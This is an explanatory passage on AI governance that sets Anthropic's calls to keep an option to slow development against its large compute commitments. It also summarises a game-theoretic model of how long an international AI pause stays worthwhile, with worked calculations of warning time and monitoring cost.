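Anthropic has argued for keeping the option to slow down as its commitments have grown. In June, its research institute recommended preserving that option in the same week that the company filed for its public offering, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. Days later, Amodei renewed the call for government power to block dangerous models. That same day, a group including Apollo, Blackstone and Broadcom unveiled a plan to raise about $35 billion for Anthropic's computing, according to Tech Times' *Anthropic AI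 Safety Warning Meets $35B Compute Deal* (2026). More than 1,200 lab employees, including Amodei, signed July's Pacing the Frontier petition, which asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, Fortune (2026) reported. Contract terms that allow for a slowdown would be an inexpensive addition to those tools.

Delay also matters between countries. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower that both pause. Their compute keeps growing, so the longer the pause had lasted, the faster a follower that secretly resumed work would catch up. Catching up would take 12 months at the start of the pause but only 5.7 months after two years. With less warning, each side needs more monitoring, and neither will pay more for monitoring than it gains from the agreement. In the main example, the agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. The agreement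 would last at least 31.8 months if monitoring cost half as much, but the countries would never agree if it cost twice as much. These dates depend on values Gan chose for illustration.

Gan's paper doesn't cover contracts, but its formula gives a rough idea of their effect. The least warning time that keeps an agreement worthwhile is

warning time = monitoring cost × ln(gain from cheating ÷ gain from cooperating) ÷ gain from cooperating

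Both gains are measured against an open race. With Gan's values, the countries need 27 × ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5) ÷ 1.5, or 6.9 months, of warning. Each country gains 1.5 units from cooperating, of which 0.6 is money it saves by not developing new models. If earlier commitments wiped out a fifth of that saving in both countries, the countries would need 9.1 months of warning, and the agreement would last only until about month 10. If commitments wiped out half of it, the countries would need 13.6 months, more than they have even at the start, so there would be no agreement.

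Only spending that a country can't avoid, such as on half-built data centres and chips already on order, counts toward its loss. Rent that an American lab owes an American cloud company doesn't count, because the money stays in the country. Income from serving customers would offset some of the loss.

Postponing payments would not slow the growth of compute, which shortens the warning time. In Gan's model, if compute doubled every three months instead of every six, the agreement would end after 10.9 months. A clause that also postponed chip deliveries could help if both countries adopted it, but chipmakers would lose sales and so have more reason to oppose it than a clause that only postponed payments.
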